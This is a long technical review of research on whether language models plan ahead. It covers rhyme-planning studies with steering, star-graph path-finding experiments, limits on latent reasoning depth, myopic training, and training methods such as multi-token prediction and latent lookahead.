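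Studies seem to disagree about where models plan mostly because they intervene at different positions. Changing the cue word works in nearly every model because any rhyming strategy depends on it. Changing the line break works only if the model has moved information about the rhyme there and uses it from that position, which in these studies holds for Haiku and two Gemma models. Jacopin also tried steering Gemma 2 2B at the final token of the prompt, using average differences between rhyme groups, the kind of vector that Maar and colleagues use. This never produced the target word. The method does work at the cue word, so its failure at the final token doesn't show that small models lack information about rhyme.

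### Whether the line leads up to its rhyme

Backward planning is easier to distinguish from a late lookup because it must affect the words before the rhyme. In an example from Maar and colleagues, Gemma2 9B normally followed a first line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards an "-ight" rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". "Golden" makes "light" a natural ending even for a reader who hasn't seen the first line.

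To turn this observation into a test, they removed the last word of a second line, deleted the first line so that nothing indicated a rhyme, and had the model fill in the missing word. If the earlier words had nothing to do with the rhyme, the model should choose a word from the original rhyme family no more often than from the other families. All 23 models chose the original family more often. For lines written under steering, the models chose the new family about as often as they chose the original family for unsteered lines. Steering had therefore changed the middle of the line to favour the new rhyme, and this is the main basis for the researchers' claim that planning is universal.

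Part of this effect could come from subject matter. Many words in "-ight" relate to light and darkness, so a first line that ends in one of them may lead to a second line about the same subject, which favours "night" or "bright" whether or not the model planned a rhyme. A steering vector averaged over such lines may also carry some of this meaning. Subject matter is unlikely to explain the whole effect across ten rhyme families, but the test doesn't separate meaning from sound.

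The test also doesn't show when the model starts to prepare the rhyme. A model that first attends to the cue word three words before the end of the line could still write "a golden light" and pass. Maar and colleagues found signs of this late preparation in Gemma2 9B. They ran the model without steering but replaced the outputs of two attention heads with those from a steered run. In four couplets, this reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the steering's effect on the next words. The two heads attend to the cue word and the line break throughout the second line, but they have a substantial effect only at certain positions, usually towards the end.

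Steering can influence a line much earlier than that. In one couplet by Gemma3 27B, steering the rhyme from "-ee" to "-ight" changed the most probable word after the opening "Now" from "it" to "all". But neither word obviously leads to a rhyme, and the probabilities shifted strongly only at a later comma.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the changed words help the model reach the new rhyme. For each couplet, they took the normal second line and the one written under steering, removed the last word of both, and had the model complete each line while they continued to steer it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often from both lines, whereas it should have done so more often from the steered line if the changed words helped. Without steering, it completed the steered line with the original rhyme almost 60 per cent of the time, so the new wording hadn't ruled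 out the old rhyme.

In the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, steering did change the middle of the line more than random sampling would have. Hanna and Ameisen still see no strong backward planning in these couplets, although the larger models' results pointed slightly in that direction.

A difference between the two tests could explain both results. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and switched off the steering, so only the wording of the second line could favour a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen left the steering on, with the features for the new sound at seven times their original strength. A modest preference in the wording would show up in the first test but could easily be hidden in the second, because the steering pushes towards the new rhyme whichever line is used.

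Qwen3 models seem to rhyme poorly for their size. Maar and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned Gemma3 1B rhymed slightly better than Qwen3 8B. A lack of backward planning in Qwen3 may therefore be weak evidence about other models of the same size. Rankings based on steering are also uncertain. Jacopin found that steering vectors of this type had an average length of 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. Multiplying both by 1.5, as Maar and colleagues do, doesn't steer each model equally strongly.

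Among the open models, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B are the best candidates for the kind of planning seen in Haiku. When Maar and colleagues steered these two models at the line break, the measures of planning were close to those from steering at the cue word. A change after the cue word therefore altered both the ending and the words leading up to it, which meets the two conditions for planning a rhyme sound. However, the researchers steered towards a family of rhyming words, so their results don't show that either model had chosen "light" rather than "night" before it began the line.

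In the other open models, the evidence for backward planning is compatible with preparing only the last few words. Hanna and Ameisen found possible examples of this in a minority of couplets by Qwen-3 (14B), where features for a particular rhyming word became active shortly before the model wrote it. A feature for "night", for example, was active before the model wrote "in the night". They then amplified such features while models continued sentences from children's stories. In one story, the original continuation had a girl see a cat and follow it, but with amplification she "saw a cat in the night". Amplifying a feature for "dream" often led to "recurring dream".

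Such adaptation was rare. Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10 per cent of the steered texts contained the chosen word, stayed coherent and adapted the wording to it. The proportion rose with model size, but the plans covered a short phrase rather than a whole line.

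## Finding the first step of a path in one pass

A language model can rhyme well without planning, so a successful couplet is weak evidence that it looked ahead. Path-finding puzzles provide clearer evidence because, in the simplest kind, a model that doesn't look ahead can only guess the first step, and the experimenter knows exactly how often a guess will be right.

### One hard token and several easy ones

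The puzzle uses a star graph, in which several branches of equal length leave one central point. The points are called nodes and the connections between them edges. This star has three branches of three edges each:

```
       12 --- 4 --- 31
      /
     7 --- 25 --- 18 --- 9
      \
       40 --- 3 --- 16
```

The model has to find the path from 7 to 9 without seeing the drawing. Its prompt lists the nine edges in random order, such as "3 16, 7 25, 12 4, 18 9, 7 40, 4 31, 25 18, 7 12, 40 3", and then gives the start and the target. The correct path is 7, 25, 18, 9.

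Almost all the difficulty is in choosing the first step, 25. Once the model has written it, only one edge leads onward, to 18, and then only one leads to 9. But three edges leave the 7, and nothing near it shows which one leads to 9. If the last edges of the top two branches were 4–9 and 18–31 instead, the correct first step would be 12, even though the edges around the 7 would be the same. A model that picks a neighbour of the 7 at random is right one time in three.

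Working back from the target is much easier. The 9 occurs in only one edge, with 18. The 18 occurs in one other edge, with 25, which is a neighbour of 7. This finds the first step in two lookups, without searching the other branches. In general, a branch of m edges takes m − 1 lookups. A model could do one lookup per token if it wrote the path backwards, but if it has to begin with 25, it must do all the lookups in its hidden states in a single forward pass.

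### The copying shortcut

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, introduced this task and found that models trained in the usual way do about as well as picking a branch at random. They tested a small transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which passes a running state from token to token instead of using attention. Each model trained on 200,000 puzzles of one shape, with new random numbers on the nodes every time. The models fit their training puzzles perfectly, but on new puzzles of the same shape with ten branches, they found the right path only about 10 per cent of the time.

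Bachmann and Nagarajan blame teacher forcing, the standard training method, in which the model always sees the correct earlier tokens rather than its own predictions. When the model has to predict the 18, its input already contains the 25, so it can find the edge that begins with 25 and copy the other end. It can get the 9 the same way. Transformers learn this kind of copying quickly. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to involuntary cues from its trainer.

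Once the model copies, predicting the 18 and the 9 no longer helps it learn the way back from the target. Only the 25 remains as a training signal, and it doesn't reward partly correct solutions. If the model gets one lookup right and the other wrong, it arrives at an arbitrary node, and its prediction is no better than before. Suppose a model could learn any of ten operations for each of four lookups. Only one combination in 10,000 would lead to the right first node, and the training signal wouldn't distinguish near misses from the other wrong combinations. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under certain assumptions, that the time needed to learn the task from the first token alone grows exponentially with the number of steps. Ordinary training doesn't try combinations one by one, so the proof makes the failure plausible but doesn't show that it is unavoidable.

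Two measurements fit this account. When the researchers put a randomly chosen neighbour of the centre into the path, the models followed that branch to its end nearly 100 per cent of the time, whether or not it led to the target. Their accuracy on the first node, however, was no better than guessing. When a model fails on the star graph, it chooses the wrong branch at the first step and then follows that branch correctly. This differs from the more familiar problem of small errors accumulating in autoregressive models. With an error rate of 1 per cent per token, a text of 200 tokens will contain at least one error about 87 per cent of the time.

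The researchers then trained models to write the path in reverse, as 9, 18, 25, 7. Accuracy rose sharply, and even the models trained from scratch could solve the task. In reverse, each token follows from the previous one by a single lookup, so the copying that caused the forward models to fail is now the correct method. The puzzle and the training method were otherwise the same, so the improvement came from the change in output order.

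*On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) found that an autoregressive model also stayed at chance on stars with five branches. Models that can fill in an answer's tokens in any order reached near-perfect accuracy, and only filling in the path backwards from the target gave them a robust training signal. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) found that predicting several tokens at once can also fix the failure.

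### Whether the shortcut is to blame

Bachmann and Nagarajan expected the same problem in tasks such as writing stories. A novel may present a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that depends on the backstory. A model that learns to produce the resolution from the text before it might never learn to choose the backstory in advance. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test this, and Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, considers the conjecture unfounded or at least extremely limited.

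Frydenlund first confirmed the failure under more favourable conditions, by training small autoregressive transformers on 100 million puzzles. The puzzles were newly generated throughout training so that the models could not memorise them. The models still failed to learn the original task, even on a graph with nine nodes. Frydenlund then made small changes, many of which let the models succeed on small graphs.

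One change made the target a random node on the correct branch, so the model sometimes had to find the way to 18 and sometimes the way to 9. The model still wrote out the whole branch, and teacher forcing still revealed the earlier nodes, so the copying shortcut was as available as before. Models nevertheless learned to choose the right first node. Frydenlund argues that nearer targets are easier versions of the same problem, so a model can learn to go back one edge, then two, and then further. On this view, the original task is hard because it never rewards learning part of the solution, and the shortcut matters mainly because copying is enough to predict the tokens that could otherwise have rewarded it.

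The change was less effective in a setup closer to the original, with a fixed set of training puzzles and the target named after the edge list, where it worked in only 3 of 20 runs. Details unrelated to lookahead therefore also contribute to the failure, including the random order of the edges. If "18 9" comes before "25 18" in the prompt, the hidden states at the first edge can't contain information from the second, so a model has to learn to connect edges in either order. When Frydenlund listed each branch's edges from the centre outwards, mixed in with those of the other branches, models could learn the task without any other change.

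A further experiment removed the choice between branches. Before writing the path, the models had to list the first node of each branch together with its last node, in numerical order. For the star above, the list would begin with 12 and 31. The models learned to write the 12 but usually failed to produce the 31, although this only requires following one branch to its end. They solved the task in 4 of 80 runs. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing a branch in the hidden states rather than choosing among branches, and questions whether the puzzle is about planning at all. In the terms used for addition, the puzzle tests lookahead, because the 25 follows from the prompt just as the 4 of 402 follows from the sum.

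None of Frydenlund's changes worked well as the branches became longer or more numerous. Frydenlund also leaves open why models need easier versions of the problem.

A model may not need them if it has the graph stored in its parameters instead of in its prompt. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained models on the individual edges of one very large star, in both directions, and on complete paths to some of its branch ends. The models then found the paths to other branch ends, though they had never seen those paths as a whole. Nagarajan also co-wrote the paper that reported the original failure.

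The researchers attribute the success to how the models store nodes. Training on single edges placed the vectors for nodes on the same branch close together, even if those nodes had never appeared side by side. A model can then find the first step by picking the centre's neighbour whose vector is closest to the target's, instead of making a series of lookups. A model can't learn this arrangement in advance for a graph that first appears in the prompt. The result therefore limits what the star graph implies about questions a model answers from memorised facts, but not about problems stated in the prompt.

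### Practice at every depth

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, got transformers to look much further ahead by controlling the puzzles they were trained on. Each puzzle was a graph whose branches could divide and rejoin, and the model had to name only the next node on a path to the goal. A puzzle's lookahead was the number of steps a search from the start must cover to identify the right direction. The researchers trained a six-layer model on 883 million puzzles, with every lookahead from 1 to 20 equally common and the graphs designed to make simple rules of thumb useless. The model solved new puzzles almost perfectly at every lookahead in that range.

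Performance depended heavily on the mix of puzzles used in training. In graphs generated at random, the goal is usually only one or two steps away, and greater lookaheads become exponentially rarer. A model trained on such graphs was unreliable even at a lookahead of 5, though its training included some puzzles of that kind. A model trained on the balanced mix, with lookaheads up to 12, could also handle 13 and 14 but nothing beyond.

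To find out how the successful models worked, the researchers disturbed the attention at each layer and traced which changes affected the answer. For nearly all the puzzles they examined, they could reconstruct a method they call path merging. Each node's hidden state holds a set of nodes reachable from it, and each layer combines sets that overlap. In the star above, one layer can record that 25 leads to 18 and that 18 leads to 9, and the next can combine these to record that 25 leads to 9. Because the sets can double in reach at every layer, a few layers are enough for a long path. The trained models often merged smaller sets than they could have, which may be why they didn't work far beyond the depths they were trained on.

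This is a lot of search for a single pass, but unlike an autoregressive language model, the main model let every position attend to every other, including later ones, so the random order of the edges caused no difficulty. In a separate experiment on scaling, Saparov and colleagues also trained autoregressive transformers, which had the same trouble as the main design. As the graphs grew, fewer training runs succeeded, and larger models did not consistently need less training to find the solution. Letting the model write out its search did not solve the problem of large graphs either.

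Theoretical results confirm that these failures are not due to a lack of layers. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can check whether a target lies within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps. With eight layers, that is 33 steps, if the hidden states are large enough for the number of nodes. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, study a simplified transformer with L layers that can determine whether two nodes are connected in graphs up to 3^L steps across. Training on graphs within that limit pushes the model towards this exact method, while training on larger graphs pushes it towards a rule of thumb based on how many edges each node has.

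### How deep a strategy models find

The contrast between total failure in the original task and a lookahead of 20 led Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, to ask how many steps a model can discover when training offers no easier puzzles to start from. They trained each model on stars with a fixed number of branches (2, 3, 4, 5 or 10) and a fixed branch length. The model output only the first node after the centre, so teacher forcing had no earlier path nodes to reveal and the copying shortcut was impossible. This also removed the training signal that those nodes could have provided.

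They started with branches of three edges and added one edge at a time, retraining from the original model for each length, until the model failed. They call the number of edges in a branch the number of planning steps, so the star drawn above requires three. Stars with two edges per branch don't count, because the model can name the node next to the target.

To compare results across different numbers of branches, they converted accuracy into a skill score:

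skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

where k is the number of branches. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect record gives 1. A model has "latent planning capacity" at a given length if its skill is detectably above zero for at least one number of branches. The threshold is strict in one sense, since a guessing model would have less than one chance in 100,000 of reaching it in any one test. But it is low as a standard of performance. With ten branches and 100 test puzzles, 26 correct answers are enough.

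| Model | Examples of each type of star | Longest branch with above-chance results |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million parameters | 100,000 | 3 edges |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 edges |
| Qwen 3-8B | 10,000 | 4 edges |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 edges |
| Qwen 3-32B | 2,000 | 5 edges |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 edges |
| GPT-5.4 | 3, in the prompt | 7 edges |

The researchers trained the first model from scratch and fine-tuned the next five, all pretrained, on the puzzles. OpenAI does not allow such training for GPT-5.4, so they switched off its reasoning and put three solved puzzles in the prompt, with answers but no working. Without these examples, it reached five.

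For the small transformer, this agrees more closely with the earlier failures when path length is counted in edges. Bachmann and Nagarajan's path length of 5 includes the central node, so their branches had four edges, as did those in Frydenlund's nine-node graph. Xu and colleagues' small transformer also failed at four edges, even with 32 layers instead of 8. Graph size doesn't explain the limit, since GPT-4o could solve stars with ten branches of three edges (31 nodes) but not stars with two branches of six edges (13 nodes).

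The low threshold matters little for the models that received further training. Their skill was nearly always close to 1 or close to 0, and they typically moved from one to the other abruptly during training. They first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which gives chance accuracy, and then either found the whole strategy or began to memorise the training puzzles. The threshold matters much more for GPT-5.4. With examples in the prompt, its average skill was 0.99 at four edges, 0.82 at five and 0.63 at six. It answered only about 42 per cent of six-edge stars with ten branches correctly. "Seven steps" is therefore the greatest length at which Xu and colleagues could detect any ability, and performance was already unreliable at shorter lengths.

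The exact limit is also somewhat uncertain for the other models. At five edges, Qwen 3-32B succeeded with four and five branches but failed with two, three and ten. GPT-4o succeeded with every number of branches except four. Puzzle difficulty doesn't explain this pattern, since a star with four branches should not be harder than one with ten. Luck seems to play a part in whether a training run finds the strategy, so more runs might have raised some limits by a step. GPT-4o also trained on only 100 examples of each type. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might help it, but consider this unlikely because the failures were abrupt and larger training sets did not remove the limit in the open models.

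### Discovering a strategy and carrying it out

A model may fail on a long branch because it never learned to work back from the target, or because it can't do so for enough steps in one pass. To tell these apart, Xu and colleagues tested models on branches longer than the ones they had trained on. GPT-4o and Qwen 3-32B, trained on branches of five edges, performed above chance on branches of up to eight, though one passage in the paper implies nine for GPT-4o. Models trained directly on six, seven or eight edges did no better than chance. So the models could evidently work back through more steps in one pass than they could learn to from direct training on branches of that length.

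When the models failed on longer branches, they often named a later node on the correct branch instead of the first. For example, if the middle branch of the star above continued from 9 to a new target, 52, a model that answered 18 would have worked back from 52 through 9 and stopped one lookup too early. For Qwen 2.5-7B, 95 per cent of errors were on the correct branch. This model had trained only on branches of three edges, so it may have learned to go back exactly two edges instead of continuing until it reached a neighbour of the centre. That explanation fits the larger models less well. They also solved branches shorter than those they had trained on, and a smaller share of their errors were on the correct branch.

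The attention patterns of the small transformer also suggest that it worked backwards. When it succeeded on stars with three or more branches, it concentrated its attention on the correct branch. In the clearest cases, lower layers attended to the target and higher layers to edges nearer the centre. When it failed, it spread its attention evenly. Xu and colleagues did not test whether changing the attention changed the answers, so this is weaker evidence than the reconstruction by Saparov and colleagues.

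In a control experiment, the models learned to write out the nodes from the target back to the first step before giving their answer. After about 20 training updates, all the pretrained models tested this way solved branches of 20 edges almost perfectly. The small transformer solved them too, except when there were ten branches. The method is therefore easy to learn when training shows every step, and easy to carry out when the model can write out each step.

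The researchers then removed the written steps one at a time while they continued to train the small transformer. On star graphs with two branches, it eventually solved paths of six edges without writing out any steps, twice the length it had reached when trained on the answer alone. With more branches, it didn't get past three edges. Its layers could therefore carry out a longer search than it had learned from the answer alone, at least on the simplest graphs.

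Given these results, it is misleading to treat five or seven steps as the amount of hidden reasoning that fits into a forward pass. The figure for the trained models is the depth they could discover from an all-or-nothing signal at a single fixed length, and ordinary training usually provides more guidance. Text contains easy and hard versions of many problems, much like the mixture that let Saparov and colleagues reach a lookahead of 20. But hard versions may be rare in ordinary text, and in their experiments a model did not learn deep search from data that seldom included it. Xu and colleagues regard the limit as support for monitoring models through their written reasoning, but they leave open whether it extends beyond planning tasks.

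### Models released since

GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and later models do more without written reasoning. Redwood Research's estimate of about three minutes of human working time was for GPT-5.5. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* applied much of the same test suite to Astra, a newer OpenAI model, and roughly estimated 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is imprecise because the tests have become too easy. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, while GPT-5.5 did so on 4. Astra also did much better than GPT-5.5 on tasks made of dependent steps, including one in which each lookup gives the starting point for the next.

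Subramani compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 newly written prompts that both models had to answer without reasoning first. Several prompts are shorter or longer versions of the same chain of facts. In the shortest, the model has to recall the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Longer versions describe Belgrade indirectly.

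| How the question identifies the city | Astra correct | Sol correct |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five such steps when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and that Sol can manage two or three. The test is informal, with 20 to 50 attempts per question, and Subramani selected the questions in the table as instructive. But Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts, and its accuracy in the table falls as the chain gets longer, as expected if it works through the steps.

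These numbers can't be converted to star-graph steps. In a star-graph task, the prompt lists every edge and each lookup is the same operation. Subramani's questions require the model to recall a different kind of fact at each step, so an error can come from a missing fact as well as from a lack of computation. We therefore can't tell from Astra's four or five steps whether it would manage more or fewer than GPT-5.4's seven on a star graph.

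Subramani suspects that Astra benefits from its looped layers. For example, a model might retrieve facts about rivers in its lower layers but work out which river is meant only in its upper layers. An ordinary transformer would then identify the river too late to retrieve facts about it, but in a looped one the lower layers can use the river's identity on the next round. This could make a large difference even if the total depth hardly changes. OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, which Subramani finds unsatisfying because it doesn't give a mechanism.

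Small-scale experiments give some support to the looping explanation. In *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) trained five versions of one transformer from scratch on path-like reasoning problems. The standard version and one that wrote out its reasoning both did well on problems of familiar length but poorly on longer ones. Two versions that reused their hidden states over several rounds did better on longer problems, and their internal states were consistent with a search spreading outwards from the start. Testing Astra on star graphs of increasing depth would help to show whether it has gained a similar ability, since those puzzles require no recall of facts.

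## What training rewards, and what changes with the order

Transformers have enough layers to solve star graphs that they fail to learn, so training must be at least part of the cause. Standard training scores a model only on the next token. This directly rewards some hidden lookahead, because a model that ignores carries gets a worse score on the 4 in the sum 402. But Claude 3.5 Haiku also activates features for "rabbit" at the line break, where the next word is "His". It is less obvious why the same training would make a model prepare for tokens after the next one.

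### How a later token shapes earlier computation

During training, a model predicts every token of a text in one pass, and the training procedure adds up the losses. Let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j and hᵢ a hidden state at position i. Later positions can attend to position i, so a change in hᵢ can change their losses too. Training therefore adjusts the computation at position i according to the sum

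∂ℓᵢ/∂hᵢ + ∂ℓᵢ₊₁/∂hᵢ + … + ∂ℓₙ/∂hᵢ,

where each term measures how much a small change in hᵢ would change one of the losses. The first term concerns the next token. The others reward the model for computing something at position i that only a later position will use.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways a hidden state can come to contain information useful for later tokens. In pre-caching, the model does work that is useless for the next token but useful for a later one. Breadcrumbs are information computed for the next token that also happens to help later. The "accountant" features in Qwen-3 are breadcrumbs, because the model needs them to choose "an" and can use them again for the noun. The small addition models of Quirke and colleagues probably pre-cache when they label columns while reading the question, since no label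 could help predict the next random digit.

### Cutting the signal from later positions

Wu and colleagues measured pre-caching by training models without it. Their "myopic training" keeps the first term of the sum and drops the rest. Later positions can still attend to earlier hidden states, but their losses no longer affect how the model computes those states. The model can still leave breadcrumbs, but training no longer rewards pre-caching. The difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, the "myopia gap", measures how much pre-caching helps.

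They first built a task that requires preparation. At each position, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, and has to output

yₙ = xₙ if the switch is off,
yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀) if it is on.

A two-layer transformer can do this by computing one sine per position in its first layer and adding up ten of them in its second. But sin(10xₙ) is never needed at position n, so a myopic model has no reason to compute it there and would have to compute all ten sines at once. Always answering 0 gives a loss of 1.26. The ordinary models had losses of 0.096 or less, and the myopic ones had losses between 0.97 and 1.26. Linear probes could also recover sin(10xₙ) at position n after the first layer of the ordinary models. The probes could not have computed it from xₙ themselves, because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) have almost no linear relationship. The ordinary models computed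 the sines in advance even when the switch was on only 1 per cent of the time, in which case about 90 per cent of the sines (0.99¹⁰) are never needed.

Ordinary text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on passages of 64 tokens. Its loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier positions at all had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of context, so breadcrumbs account for most of that benefit in a model of this size.

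The ordinary model does give up a little accuracy on the next token to help predict later ones. The myopic model predicted better at the start of a text, where there are few earlier tokens to use, but it soon fell behind. In another test, Wu and colleagues trained a model only to predict the next token but let it attend to the ordinary model's earlier hidden states. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

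They also tested Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found that the gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters up. They conclude that pre-caching matters more in larger models. This experiment is less clean because it started from models that had already had ordinary training, so the myopic versions may have kept some of the preparation they had learned. The passages were again only 64 tokens long, so the experiment did not test preparation over longer distances.

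### Features with no immediate use

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add another explanation, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so a feature it learns because it is useful at one position can also appear at positions where it has no use. The column labels in the addition models could have arisen partly this way.

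Rofin and colleagues tested this on a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. At any point in a game, some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, so tracking them doesn't help predict the next token. Probes could still read those squares from the hidden states, though less accurately than the squares that mattered. The researchers then retrained the model and split each update into three parts: one from the next token, one from later positions through the current position's hidden state, and one through shared parameters. For the squares that didn't affect the next move, the next token's contribution was indistinguishable from zero. The other two contributions were positive, and the one through shared parameters appeared to be larger. Because shared parameters can also contribute to such features, finding one does not prove pre-caching, let alone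 planning.

Rofin and colleagues also applied myopic training to very small models that learned to write children's stories. The loss rose from 2.53 to 3.29, a gap more than six times as large as GPT-2's. If pre-caching grows with scale, model size can't explain the larger gap. The stories may depend more on preparation, but the two methods also differ. Wu and colleagues still let later losses adjust the parameters that attention uses to read earlier states. Rofin and colleagues describe a cut that blocks this too, so their myopic models had less opportunity to learn how to use the past, and the gap probably reflects more than a lack of preparation. It had little to do with grammar, since probes for parts of speech and sentence structure did about equally well on the myopic and ordinary models.

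The same study examined why probes can sometimes predict later tokens in Gemma 2 2B. For many features, the researchers compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one. They then trained linear probes to predict tokens several places ahead. These probes relied more on features that mainly affected the next prediction than on features that mainly affected later ones. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is good evidence about what linear probes pick up, but a model can also use information that such probes would miss. For example, a feature for a rhyme sound could determine a word ten tokens later without helping to predict any of the next five.

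How much a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information the hidden states contain about later tokens. On strings from an artificial grammar, this information faded within a few tokens. On a task that rewards working backwards from the end, the hidden states contained a comparatively large amount of it, even in models trained only to predict the next token.

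### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction encourages lookahead by rewarding it at the position where it happens. The input stays the same, but at each position the model has to predict several of the following tokens instead of one. Information about those tokens then improves the score at that position, whether or not a later position learns to use it. The additional predictions usually come from extra output modules that developers can remove after training, so the model still writes one token at a time. This training can also overcome the failure on star graphs.

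*LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions of multi-token prediction in models with about 1.5 billion parameters. One version, from Meta, has a separate module for each later token. Another follows DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model trained to predict one extra token. The researchers' own version predicts the model's hidden states at later positions rather than the tokens, and adds at most 1 per cent to the parameter count.

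One test of planning used Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 4 and 10 and a target of 50, one solution is (4 + 3 − 2) × 10. A player who starts with 4 × 10 = 40 has calculated correctly but can no longer reach 50. With ordinary training, the model solved 46.4 per cent of puzzles with new targets. It solved 58.9 per cent with a simplified form of Meta's version that predicted up to eight tokens, and 56.7 per cent with LightMTP. Both methods also left the target within reach after the first equation more often. This is better evidence of lookahead than the final score, which could rise from fewer arithmetic errors alone.

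The extra predictions compete with next-token prediction, which became worse in the Meta and DeepSeek versions but hardly worsened in LightMTP. The DeepSeek version did no better with eight tokens of lookahead than with four. Outside puzzles, the benefits were modest. On school mathematics problems, LightMTP's best score was 5.7 per cent, against 4.9 for ordinary training, a difference within the variation between training runs. In code, models trained to predict several tokens made fewer errors such as undefined names and broken syntax. Czinczoll and colleagues interpret this as better local coherence, not necessarily a better understanding of the task.

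### Putting part of the future into the text

*Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) changes the training text and leaves the model and training objective almost unchanged. Its method, Trelawney, copies a later piece of a text to an earlier point and encloses the copy in two special markers. Half of the training examples contain such an insertion.

In the star graph from the previous section, the path was 7, 25, 18, 9. With Trelawney, the model might train on "7, [18], 25, 18, 9", where the square brackets stand for the markers. To predict the first 18, the model only has to go back one edge from the target, 9, and 25 is one more edge back. The insertion splits a two-step lookup into two single steps, much as writing the path in reverse would.

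After training, the model can write normally, or the software can insert the opening marker so that the model states a goal before it continues. A user can also supply the goal. Thankaraj and colleagues tested these options on Llama-3.2-1B. On stars with 20 branches of four edges, the model found only 5 per cent of paths after ordinary training, which is no better than chance. After training with Trelawney, it found every path, even when it wrote normally without stating a goal. It had no written intermediate step to use, so it must have done the lookups in its hidden states. It had evidently learned this hidden lookahead by training on text that contained the goals.

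On longer paths, with two branches of nine edges, the model was still at chance when it wrote normally, but got 91 per cent right when it first wrote a goal of its own. This required training on randomly chosen pieces of the path; accuracy was only 57 per cent with pieces from a fixed position. Random pieces probably worked better because they include problems of different difficulty, which also helped in Frydenlund's experiments. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with Trelawney solved these longer paths without stating a goal.

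The researchers knew which tokens were hard in these puzzles and what would make a useful goal, but ordinary text does not come with this information. For children's stories, they so inserted randomly chosen later sentences, each with a note of how far ahead it was. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred stories written towards a supplied goal in 77 per cent of comparisons with an ordinary model that saw examples in its prompt. When neither model had a goal, GPT-4 preferred the Trelawney stories in only 40 per cent of cases, with a confidence interval of 36 to 45 per cent. This result suggests that the method slightly harmed ordinary story writing, mainly in how the stories ended, although Thankaraj and colleagues conclude that it does no harm.

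### Looking ahead in hidden states before committing

A Sudoku puzzle shows why it might help a model to look ahead without writing anything. If the first blank in a row could be 1 or 3, and a later blank in the same row can only be 3, then the first must be 1. But a model that writes from left to right has to fill the first blank before it reaches the later one.

*Thinking into the Future* describes a training method called latent lookahead. At a chosen position, the model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input, in place of a token, and repeats this a set number of times. Training requires the first of these states to predict the next token, the second to predict the one after that, and so on. The states can attend to each other in both directions, so a later one can correct an earlier one. The model then writes its next token from the first state.

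The researchers trained two-layer transformers from scratch on four tasks. For comparison, they gave one model the same number of "pause tokens", blank tokens that give the model extra computation without requiring it to predict the intermediate steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Ordinary training | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
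| 9 × 9 Sudoku | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
| Which of two nodes a starting node leads to | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
| Mazes | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

Extra computation alone produced about half of the gain on the small Sudoku and none of it on the full-size puzzle. Du and colleagues had suspected a similar effect in their own lookahead model on some tasks. More layers didn't substitute for lookahead either, since an ordinary model with 32 layers solved only 80 per cent of the small puzzles. The difference of three percentage points on mazes is too small to mean much, because it amounts to six mazes in a test set of 200.

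The method did much less for models that already had ordinary training. When the researchers added it to Qwen2.5-0.5B, the model did not improve at Sudoku, and its score on school mathematics problems rose only from 46.3 to 47.0 per cent. They suggest that such models may already have learned to look ahead, but that can hardly explain the Sudoku result, because the model solved very few puzzles with either kind of training. They also observe that the new behaviour is hard to teach to an existing model, which fits that result better.

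### Filling in the easy positions first

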